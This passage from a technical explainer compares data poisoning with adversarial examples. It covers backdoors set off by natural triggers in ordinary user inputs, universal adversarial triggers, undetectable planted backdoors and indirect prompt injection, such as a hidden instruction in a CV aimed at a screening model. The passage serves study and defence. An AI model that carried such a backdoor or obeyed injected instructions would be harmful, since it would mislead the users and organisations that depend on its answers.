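# Controlling model predictions on ordinary user inputs through data poisoning, and how this differs from adversarial examples

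## Training, prediction and two ways to attack a model

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered at the time of use so that an unchanged model gets it wrong. Both are studied in adversarial machine learning, and both can make a model give a wrong answer that the attacker chose. An attacker who uses adversarial examples needs access to the input, while one who uses poisoning needs access to some of the training data. After poisoning the data, the attacker may not need to touch any input, so the model can give the wrong answer to an innocent user who typed an ordinary sentence.

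### How a model gets its parameters

A film-review classifier reads a sentence and labels it positive or negative. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, trained one on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a public collection of labelled review text with 67,439 training examples. The film-review figures below come from their classifier.

A classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write the function as $F_\Theta$, where $\Theta$ stands for all the parameters. For an input $x$, the output $F_\Theta(x)$ is a list of probabilities, one per label, and the prediction is the label with the highest probability. If the parameters are set well, a sentiment classifier assigns most of the probability for "I loved every minute" to the positive label, whereas random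 parameters give arbitrary probabilities.

Training is the search for a good setting. The algorithm goes through examples $x_i$ whose labels $z_i$ are already known, measures with a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ how far each prediction lies from its label, and adjusts $\Theta$ to bring the total down:

$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Nobody solves this exactly for a large network, but approximate methods work well. The sum includes every example in the training set, and the formula has no term for where an example came from. An example with a false label therefore affects the parameters in the same way as a correctly labeled one.

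When training ends, the parameters stop changing. The developer evaluates the model on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training, then uses it on unlabelled reviews. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the two periods the training stage and the deployment stage. Much of the research literature calls the deployment stage "test time". Every prediction at test time uses the same parameters, $\Theta^{*}$, regardless of who sent the review.

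A language model works similarly, but it takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training doesn't require anyone to write labels, because existing text already shows which token comes next. To produce a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again. Its parameters also stay fixed while it answers, so a user's message doesn't change the model unless the developer later collects it for another round of training.

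### Who supplies the data

Developers of large language models train them in stages, and different people supply the data at each.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses mostly text from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. No staff could read that much text. The web text comes from anyone who has posted it publicly, and most of them didn't intend it as training data.

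Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. The model was first trained on ideal answers that people had written to prompts. People then compared answers and marked the better one, a second model was trained to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained the main model to give answers that the second model scored highly. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and the data is of higher quality. It comes from annotators, sometimes a large pool of outside participants. A company that adapts the finished model to its own business may train it further on its own records.

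The film-review classifier was also trained in steps, on a smaller scale. Wallace and colleagues started with RoBERTa Base, a language model that others had already pretrained on general text, and then trained it on the 67,439 labelled examples. They also point out that labels often come from users, as when people flag an email as spam, and that in many such cases no one at the developer looks at the individual examples.

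### The terms, with the film-review model

One way to get a negative review labeled positive is to take a trained sentiment classifier and search for a change to the review that flips its label. The altered review is called an adversarial example. Wallace and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding a phrase of three unrelated words to negative reviews made a sentiment model label them positive. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, and a human reader would still see a negative review with some odd words in it.

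The other way is data poisoning. The attacker gets a few examples into the training set of 67,439 before training starts, the developer trains as usual, and the search settles on a different $\Theta^{*}$. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some papers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker runs or alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model. They call that model poisoning, and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training. The distinction matters when comparing results, because an attacker who controls the training has far more options.

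A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For the film-review model, the trigger could be the title of one film. The classifier would then label every sentence containing that title positive, however scathing, and handle all other reviews correctly. Poisoning can also make a model worse overall, as the earliest attacks did.

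A benign user input is one written in good faith by someone who has no part in the attack, such as a filmgoer's post saying that a film was dull. The attack may harm someone other than the writer. Wallace and colleagues imagine a company that runs a poisoned classifier over the tweets of "regular benign users" to find out what the public thinks of a product, and misjudges public opinion as a result. The people who wrote the tweets may never see the labels.

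Experimenters judge such an attack by three quantities. The first, the attack success rate, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For the film-review model, Wallace and colleagues took 100 negative sentences containing the trigger phrase and counted how many the poisoned classifier labelled positive. They also ran an unpoisoned classifier on the same sentences. This check is necessary because any classifier makes some mistakes, and a raw success rate would count them all as effects of the attack.

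Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In the film-review experiments, it fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst. This drop is so small that a developer who tests the model only on ordinary held-out reviews will most likely conclude that it is sound. Models that write free text often have no single accuracy figure, and Fendley and colleagues prefer the broader term "clean performance", which can cover several measures.

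The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Adding 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 clean ones gives a rate of about 0.07%. One can measure the rate in examples or in tokens, and the two results can differ greatly, as the first experiment below shows.

### The early history of both attacks

This part covers historical work, from 2004 to 2017, on spam filters, digit recognisers and image classifiers. The numerical results do not carry over to present-day language models, but the vocabulary comes from this work.

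Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming email, so anyone who can email the organisation can add to the training data. By controlling 1% of the training messages (101 in a set of 10,000), they made the filter mislabel so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. In one variant, attack messages making up 2% of the training set contained about 6.4 times as many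 tokens as the whole original dataset.

Their second attack, which looks more modern, aimed to keep one particular legitimate email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, out of the victim's inbox. When the attacker knew the target well, this worked 90% of the time. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target, the filter still changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The target was an ordinary email that nobody had altered. Nelson and colleagues noted that these attacks modified the filter, whereas earlier spammers had modified their spam to get past a filter.

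In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a more general kind of classifier, which separates two classes by a boundary fitted to the training points. The classifier had to tell one handwritten digit from another, such as a 7 from a 1, after training on 100 images. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This is a worst case, because they assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm and all the training data, and they concede that the second assumption is generally unrealistic. The goal was still general damage, which *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes as making the classifier get as many test samples wrong as possible, assuming the attacker does not manipulate the test data. Such damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy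 figures.

Attacks on the input go back just as far. By 2004 researchers had shown that spammers could evade simple filters by changing the wording of a message. Such attacks drew wider attention with neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give a different label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was much less effective than these deliberate changes. In one test on handwritten digits, 51% of images were still classified correctly after noise had made them hardly readable, while adversarial versions with a small fraction of that distortion always fooled the network they were made for. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including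 some trained on entirely separate data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and attributed the weakness to networks responding to their inputs in a largely linear way.

The two lines of work met in 2017, when two groups planted backdoors in image classifiers. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays a malicious outside firm to train a model. They trained a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. When they retrained the American classifier to read Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and the new model did 25% worse on average when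 the trigger was present. They distinguished backdoors, which someone plants deliberately, from adversarial examples, which they regarded as "bugs in non-malicious models". They also expected backdoor attacks to remain possible even if adversarial examples were fixed, because neural networks are supposed to be able to pick out one property of an input and treat it specially.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker with much less access, who knew neither the face-recognition model nor its training data and could only add images to the training set. About 50 added images in a set of some 600,000, a poison rate of less than 0.01%, were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. One trigger was a pair of reading glasses, and the system identified anyone who wore them in front of the camera as the person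 the attacker had chosen.

In both experiments, someone still had to supply the trigger by sticking a note on the sign or wearing the glasses. Vassilev and colleagues include this requirement in their account of backdoors in predictive models, which are the only attacks on their list that need control of both the training data and the test data. Their discussion of language models is broader and includes poisoning that takes effect on any user's query containing a certain word. A film title can be such a trigger because people who review the film write it without prompting, and Wallace and colleagues made this work with a James Bond title. The attacker then has nothing left to do after training, and the person who sets off the backdoor does not know that it exists.

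## How adversarial examples and data poisoning differ

Researchers formulate both adversarial examples and data poisoning as optimisation problems in which the attacker adjusts one quantity to push the model towards the wrong answer. The two problems differ in which quantity the attacker adjusts and which ones stay constant.

### The two attacks as optimisation problems

An attack with an adversarial example begins after training, when the parameters $\Theta^{*}$ are constants. The attacker takes one input, $x_0$, and searches for a similar input that gets the label the attacker wants. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, a study of both attacks, write this search in a form equivalent to

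$$x' = \arg\min_{x \in B_{\epsilon}(x_0)} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta^{*}}(x),\, t\right)$$

Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants, such as "positive" for a scathing film review. A low loss $\mathcal{L}$ means the model gives $t$ a high probability. The attacker may choose only from $B_{\epsilon}(x_0)$, the set of all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. For images, $\epsilon$ often caps the change to any one pixel. Vassilev and colleagues explain that text is harder to handle because words don't vary continuously and the altered text should keep its meaning. The solution, $x'$, is the adversarial example.

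An attacker who knows $\Theta^{*}$ can calculate which small changes to an input lower the loss fastest, while one who doesn't can send trial inputs to the model and study its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this second kind usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

In data poisoning, the test inputs are the constants. Wallace and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on poisoning, state the attacker's problem on two levels:

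$$\min_{D_{\text{poison}}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\left(D_{\text{adv}};\, \Theta^{*}\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\, \Theta\right)$$

The right-hand expression describes ordinary training, in which the developer minimizes the usual loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ on $D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}$, the honest training data combined with the attacker's additions. The left-hand expression describes the attacker's aim. $D_{\text{adv}}$ is a set of inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, such as negative sentences containing the title of a certain film, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the trained model's answers to these inputs are from the wrong label. The attacker looks for the $D_{\text{poison}}$ that makes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ small after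 training. The attacker doesn't change the sentences in $D_{\text{adv}}$ and influences the model's answers to them only through the trained parameters $\Theta^{*}$.

The two-level problem is much harder to solve. An attacker can test a change to an input by running the model once, but testing a set of poisoned examples exactly requires training a model. Wallace and colleagues call the exact problem intractable and use an approximation. The attacker also can't know which $\Theta^{*}$ will result, because the developer does the real training and shuffles the examples at random.

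A poisoning attacker also doesn't know the exact inputs in advance. Someone making an adversarial example already has the review, whereas $D_{\text{adv}}$ is only a guess at what users will write later. The attacker has to hope that the planted behaviour will generalise from the sentences in $D_{\text{adv}}$ to any other sentence with the trigger.

Neither expression has a term for accuracy on other reviews. Accuracy on them still tends to stay high, because clean training examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones, and a model that got many of the clean examples wrong would have a high training loss.

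### Sorting attacks by two questions

Two questions sort the attacks: did the attacker alter the training data, and did anyone alter the input?

| | Input unaltered | Input altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data unaltered** | Ordinary use | Adversarial example |
| **Training data altered** | Data poisoning with a natural trigger | Backdoor with an inserted trigger |

A review that contains a film title belongs at the bottom left, because the title is a natural trigger, meaning one that users' inputs already contain. The stop sign with the yellow note belongs at the bottom right, because the note is an inserted trigger.

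Fendley and colleagues describe a trigger as a function $\mathcal{T}$ that changes an input. When the attacker leaves test inputs alone, $\mathcal{T}(x) = x$, which they call an "identity trigger". They note that the attacker may still change the training examples, because the trigger function can differ between training and test time. The poisoned examples therefore need not resemble the inputs that later set off the behaviour.

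Poisoning without a trigger also falls at the bottom left. Examples are the two attacks on the SpamBayes filter, one aimed at a single email and the other at legitimate mail in general. A natural trigger has intermediate scope because it affects every input that shares a feature, such as a name or phrase.

Whether a trigger counts as natural can depend on the setting. The reading glasses in the face-recognition experiment were meant for the attacker, but a stranger wearing an identical pair would have unknowingly set off the backdoor. The same applies to the sunglasses and earrings used as triggers in later work cited by Vassilev and colleagues.

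### The terms in the NIST taxonomy

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2025 as AI 100-2, calls the use of adversarial examples an *evasion attack* but uses "data poisoning" in its usual sense.

The taxonomy divides poisoning attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, into four kinds:

- *Availability poisoning* degrades the model on all inputs.
- *Targeted poisoning* changes its predictions on a small number of chosen inputs.
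- *Backdoor poisoning* makes it respond in a chosen way to inputs that contain a particular pattern.
- *Model poisoning* works through control of the model's parameters.

The taxonomy also lists attackers' capabilities. Two of them, "training data control" and "testing data control", correspond to the two questions above. Others include "query access", which lets an attacker send inputs to the model and see its answers, and "resource control", which lets an attacker change documents or web pages that a generative model reads while in use.

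Natural triggers fit awkwardly into this scheme. The taxonomy's glossary defines a backdoor pattern as a transformation or insertion that someone applies to a data sample, which excludes a film title that the reviewer wrote unprompted. Targeted poisoning covers unaltered inputs, but only a small number. The closest match among attacks on predictive models is *subpopulation poisoning*, which affects every input with certain features. The taxonomy classifies it as targeted poisoning.

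For generative models, too, the NIST taxonomy's example of backdoor poisoning is a word that unlocks forbidden output when someone submits it. Its example of targeted poisoning is a model that gives bad answers whenever a user's query contains a certain word or phrase. Readers looking for natural triggers in the taxonomy can therefore start with targeted poisoning. Wallace and colleagues use "backdoor" more broadly, to include triggers that benign users supply.

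### Universal adversarial triggers

An ordinary adversarial example works for one input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would change a model's answer when added to any input. In the notation used for adversarial examples, they searched for

$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta^{*}}(s \oplus x),\, t\right)\right]$$

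Here $s$ is the added string, $s \oplus x$ is the input with the string joined to it, and $\mathbb{E}_{x}$ is the average over inputs from a dataset. The parameters are still constants.

Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Another test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model classify 99.43% of the implied sentences as contradictions. The word worked nearly as well on a model that had not been used to find it, cutting that model's accuracy on implied sentences from 90.88% to 0.50%.

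These models were small by present standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method has carried over. Vassilev and colleagues describe later attacks in which a string found using openly available language models also makes closed commercial models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

A universal trigger resembles a backdoor in that one string works on many inputs, and whoever finds it can share it with people who have no access to the model's parameters. Unlike a backdoor, nobody plants it. Wallace et al. (2019) link the SNLI triggers to known biases in the dataset, which the models learned during normal training.

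Someone must still add the string to each input, and the attacker has to accept whatever string the search produces, which is usually gibberish. A later paper with a similar title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), notes that simple checks easily catch such strings and tries to generate natural-sounding ones instead. These may get past the checks, but someone must add them to each input too.

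Poisoning removes this limit. Wallace and colleagues (2020) describe their attack as a way to turn any phrase the attacker chooses into a universal trigger. The attacker can start from a phrase that people already write and change the model to respond to it.

### Prompt injection

A language model's context is all the text it receives as input, which may include the developer's instructions and documents the system has fetched as well as the user's message. In a prompt injection, someone places text in the context that the model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. They compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

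The user writes the injected text in a direct prompt injection, while in an indirect one a third party puts it in a web page, email or file that the system later reads. For example, a job applicant can hide an instruction in white letters in a CV so that a model screening applications gives it a high rating.

To the victim, an indirect injection can look just like poisoning with a natural trigger. The recruiter made an innocent request, altered nothing, and received the answer an outsider wanted. Both attacks can start from the same kind of web page. The difference is whether the model trained on the page or read it while answering. An injection stops working once its text is gone from everything the system reads. A poisoned page can affect a model for as long as anyone uses it, even if the page disappears the day after a developer copies it into a training set.

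Prompt injection therefore belongs with adversarial examples in the two-question scheme, provided that "input" means the whole context and not only the user's words. Usage varies, though, and one paper in the NIST reference list uses the term "knowledge poisoning" for attacks on retrieval systems, which look up documents and give them to the model with the user's question. These attacks don't require the model to train on the documents, because the documents enter the context directly.

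### The attacks compared

The table assumes that the attacker controls only what each definition requires.

| | Adversarial example | Universal adversarial trigger | Indirect prompt injection | Backdoor with an inserted trigger | Poisoning with a natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | The input, and either the model, its answers or a similar model | A model to search on, then the inputs | A text that the system will read | Some training data, then the input | Some training data |
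| **When the attacker acts** | After training, for each input | After training, with one search for many inputs | After training, before the system reads the text | Before or during training, and again at test time | Before or during training |
| **Whose inputs are affected** | Those the attacker can alter | Those to which someone adds the string | Those of users whose requests bring in the text | Those to which someone adds the trigger | Those of anyone who mentions the trigger |
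| **How long it lasts** | Until the model changes enough | Until the model changes enough | While the text can still reach the context | While the backdoor survives in the parameters | While the behaviour survives in the parameters |
| **How to repair it** | Make the model more robust | Filter out the string or make the model more robust | Remove the text and limit what the system may do | Retrain without the poison or train the backdoor away | Retrain without the poison or train the behaviour away |
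| **What trace it leaves** | An altered input | The same odd string in many inputs | The planted text | Poisoned examples and altered inputs | Poisoned examples only |

The last row matters most to someone investigating a wrong answer. After any of the first four attacks, a complete record of what the model received contains something an attacker put there. After poisoning with a natural trigger, the record contains only an ordinary sentence, so the wrong answer looks like an accidental error. The evidence of the attack is in the training data, which the investigator may not have.

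### Where the two attacks meet

The boundaries between these attacks are not always sharp. Pang and colleagues combine them in one problem, in which the attacker may change both the model and the input:

$$\min_{\Theta \in M_{\delta}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \in G}\left[\min_{x \in B_{\epsilon}(x_0)} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x),\, t\right)\right]$$

$G$ is the group of inputs under attack, and $M_{\delta}$ is the set of models whose predictions on other inputs differ from the original model's by at most $\delta$ on average. If $\delta = 0$ and $G$ contains one input, the attacker can't change the model, and the solution is an adversarial example. If $\epsilon = 0$, the attacker can't change the inputs, so the attack is poisoning. If the attacker makes the same change to every input in $G$ and wants the same label for all of them, the result is a backdoor with an inserted trigger.

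An attacker can change either the input or the model. Changing the input reduces what Pang and colleagues call fidelity, its resemblance to the original. Changing the model reduces specificity, because predictions on other inputs begin to shift. They found that combining small changes to both works much better than making a large change to one. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, they allowed each attack a fifth of the change that it would normally need. The wrong label's probability was about 0.25 with the adversarial example alone, about 0.4 with the altered model alone, and more than 0.8 with both.

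The combined attack also withstood adversarial training, a standard defence that retrains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. On the retrained skin-lesion model, ordinary adversarial examples succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the combined attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with changes about a thirtieth as large.

Pang and colleagues' attacker is stronger than one who only poisons data, because it supplies the finished model and later alters the inputs as well. With benign users, $\epsilon$ is zero and the attack sacrifices only specificity. That loss can be small. When the researchers changed only the model, so that it mislabelled one unaltered image with 90% confidence, its accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.12% to 3.83%, depending on the dataset.

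*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can give a model adversarial examples it would not otherwise have. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the requested amount. The altered application fits the definition of an adversarial example, but it works because of how the firm trained the model.

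Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the model from an honestly trained one. The paper proves that any classifier can be given an undetectable backdoor if the bank can only send it inputs and see the answers. The proof relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. For certain simple networks, the paper also proves that the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read every parameter, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

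Unlike natural adversarial examples, which anyone may find and exploit, these planted ones can be exploited only with the key. The trainer can plant them even when the training method would normally produce a model with no adversarial examples. In some constructions, the trainer uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Planted examples can also require much smaller changes to the input. For an input of $d$ numbers, natural adversarial examples need a change of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, and planted ones roughly $d^{c}$, where $c$ is a small positive number. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, these changes are 100 and about 2.5.

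Suppose a training method always produces classifiers without adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there is also a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart. In that case, inspecting a model from an untrusted supplier can't establish that it is robust.

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a partial remedy, averaging the model's answers over many slightly randomised copies of the input. This protects against any change below a chosen size, whoever trained the model, but the answers become less accurate as that size grows. It doesn't address natural triggers, because they involve no change to the input. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a similar limit of certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the output. The guarantee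 covers backdoors triggered by small added patterns, but not those triggered by a meaningful feature of the input.

The undetectability proofs don't extend to natural triggers either. They require inputs that activate the backdoor to be extremely rare in ordinary data, because routine testing would otherwise find some. A film title that reviewers often mention breaks this condition, so an attacker who uses one to reach ordinary users makes the backdoor easier to detect. A tester may notice the problem after trying a few negative sentences about the film. Goldwasser and colleagues also doubt that data poisoning could produce a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with full access to the model, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces.

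### Whether control over benign inputs is the broader threat

Wallace and colleagues argue that backdoors that benign users can trigger make for a "much broader threat model". They were comparing their attack with another text backdoor from 2020, which worked only if the attacker also modified the test input. The claim holds for that comparison, because both attacks require access to the training data, but only the other attack also requires access to the input.

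The comparison with adversarial examples is less one-sided. Poisoning reaches more people. In the example of the company analysing tweets about a product, an attacker using adversarial examples would have to write or alter a large share of the tweets to change the overall result. A poisoner could change how the model labels tweets by thousands of strangers without altering the tweets themselves.

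But the poisoner must pick the trigger and the wrong answer before the developer trains the model, and can't change either afterwards without poisoning another round of training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge "numerous obstacles" to using their attack on real products, including the need for some knowledge of the victim's dataset and type of model. The developer may never collect the poisoned examples, or may filter them out. Even if the attack works, the attacker can't control when the behaviour appears, because anyone who mentions the trigger will set it off, including the developer's own testers.

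Adversarial examples have none of these drawbacks. They work on models already in use, and the attacker can often test them first and aim each one at a different wrong answer. They also require little skill. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks in the second half of 2020, by means such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. They also describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of solving an optimisation problem.

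Adversarial examples threaten more models than poisoning does, since any deployed model that accepts input from outsiders is a possible target, but a successful poisoning attack puts more people at risk, including people whose inputs no attacker could reach. The number of people at risk depends largely on the trigger, because an attack that relies on benign users has no effect until one of them writes the trigger.

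## What can act as a trigger in an ordinary input

Any trigger divides the possible inputs into two groups. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) expresses this division as a filter function, written $g$ here, with $g(x) = 1$ for every input $x$ that the attacker wants to affect and $g(x) = 0$ for the rest. The paper introduced the function for groups of similar inputs, but it can also describe inputs that contain a certain phrase, or a single photograph.

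Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from "meta-triggers", which depend on a broader property of the text, such as its syntax. Inputs on a certain topic are harder to list than inputs that contain a fixed word, because finding them all takes a reader or another model rather than a text search.

| Trigger | Who supplies it | Which inputs it reaches |
|---|---|---|
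| **A rare string** | The attacker or a helper | Those to which someone adds the string |
| **A common phrase** | Any user who writes it | All that contain the phrase |
| **A person, topic or style** | Any user who brings up the subject or writes that way | All that fit, in any wording |
| **A feature of the surroundings** | The user's voice, belongings, computer or location | All that carry the feature |
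| **Membership of a group** | Any user whose input resembles the others in the group | All in the group |
| **One chosen input** | Whoever submits it | That input, and perhaps close copies |

Only the rare string requires the attacker to do anything at test time.

### Rare strings

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger is a meaningless two-word phrase placed before a question. A small language model learns to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions in the question. In the poisoned training examples, the phrase comes first and the answer agrees with the user's suggestion. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes first. When such a backdoor works, its attack success rate is near 100% and clean accuracy stays at about 88%, so a tester would have to guess the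 phrase to find the backdoor.

Users who don't know the trigger string would have to guess it, so it has to come from somewhere else. The attacker can type it or leave it in text that the model will read. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers leaving it in web pages that an agent visits. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is the word "dormant", which the model writes in an earlier answer. The word is rare in three large collections of chats, but certain topics lead the model to use it. The user's messages need not contain the word, though someone still has to bring up one of those topics.

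*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls inserted pixel patterns "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to both poison the training and alter the image, when altering the image would have been enough. This comparison leaves out some advantages of planted weaknesses, such as the secret key in the loan example of Goldwasser and colleagues.

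### Phrases that users write anyway

The James Bond title that Wallace and colleagues used is a trigger of this kind. Two years earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed a similar trigger in a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. When a user typed the beginning of a certain sentence, such as one about buying a new phone, the model suggested the attacker's chosen brand. The researchers argue that even one suggested word may change some users' opinion of a brand, person or event.

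A phrase trigger reaches everyone who uses the phrase but misses people who express the same thought in other words. This is a minor problem for an attacker targeting a product with a distinctive name, but a bigger one for a topic such as immigration, which has no single phrase that everyone uses.

### People, topics and styles

A subject can also trigger a language model without any fixed wording. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with several kinds of trigger to test detection methods. For one kind, the poisoned examples referred to Joe Biden only by titles and variants such as "POTUS Joe". The test prompts used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the poisoned data. The models connected the two forms because they had already learned that both refer to the same person.

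Another set of models wrote negatively about a famous person whenever a prompt was about that person, even though the prompt contained no marker. In a third set, the trigger was a writing style, Generation Z slang. Users supply a style trigger just by writing as they usually do, so it could affect one group of people whatever they ask about.

Hughes and colleagues report high attack success rates across the collection, but they trained most of the models with a poison rate of 10%, far above the rates in many other experiments. The results show that models can learn such triggers, but give little indication of how few poisoned examples would be enough.

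### Features of the user's surroundings

Photographs and recordings contain many details that their makers did not choose to include. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used such details as triggers for what they call semantic backdoors, which make a model give the attacker's answer on unmodified images. Their work is an early demonstration of a natural trigger in images, though it is now dated and its image classifier had only 2.7 million parameters.

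"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" describes an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data. A server averages the resulting parameters into a new shared model and repeats the process. The attacker controls one of 100 participants and wants the model to classify cars with a particular feature as birds. The paper tests three features that already occur in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12).

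After one round that included the attacker, the shared model labelled almost 100% of the test images with the feature as birds. Its accuracy on the main task didn't drop. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued to train.

This attack was mostly model poisoning, because the attacker submitted manipulated parameters. Poisoned data alone failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, poisoned data worked, but the attacker had to control 20% of the participants to match what manipulated parameters achieved with 1%.

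The test set was also small. Jagielski and colleagues objected that Bagdasaryan and colleagues hadn't checked the attack on new green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues do describe holding out three images per feature, which they rotated and cropped into 1,000 versions, but three original photographs are still weak evidence that the backdoor would work on any green car.

Their best argument for semantic backdoors involves an attacker who wants self-driving cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor would affect every car that runs the model, and the trigger would be the advertisement itself, which the advertiser has already put up. The attacker can also control when the backdoor activates by choosing a feature that doesn't occur naturally, such as an unusual hat.

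Later work on such triggers sometimes uses altered inputs. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes a similar attack with features such as black sunglasses, but adds the sunglasses to the photographs with an image editor. These edited test images only approximate photographs of people wearing sunglasses.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made one person's natural voice the trigger in speech recognition models. When that person spoke, the model replaced the transcript with a fixed sentence, but it transcribed other people normally. The attack succeeded on 90.2% of new recordings with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet. The Whisper-medium result was unstable, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points over three training runs. The false activation rate on other speakers was 1.7% for Whisper-medium and 0% for Parakeet. Krčo and colleagues also cite earlier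 work in which the trigger was the acoustics of a particular room.

Krčo and colleagues assume the attacker controls the fine-tuning, so, as with the green cars, the attacker can do more than poison the data. Further fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. The trigger is in the speaker's voice, so it doesn't appear in a transcript.

A trigger can also come from a user's computer. Hu and colleagues used file paths that contain a company's name. These paths appear in an employee's ordinary requests.

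### Membership of a group

In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker targets a group of similar inputs, and an input triggers the behaviour by belonging to the group rather than by having a single feature that a person could identify. Jagielski and colleagues place this between single-target poisoning, where the group contains one input, and poisoning that damages the whole model, where the group contains every input.

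They measure the attack by two differences in error rate. The target damage is

$$\Pr\left[\text{poisoned model errs} \mid g(x) = 1\right] - \Pr\left[\text{clean model errs} \mid g(x) = 1\right]$$

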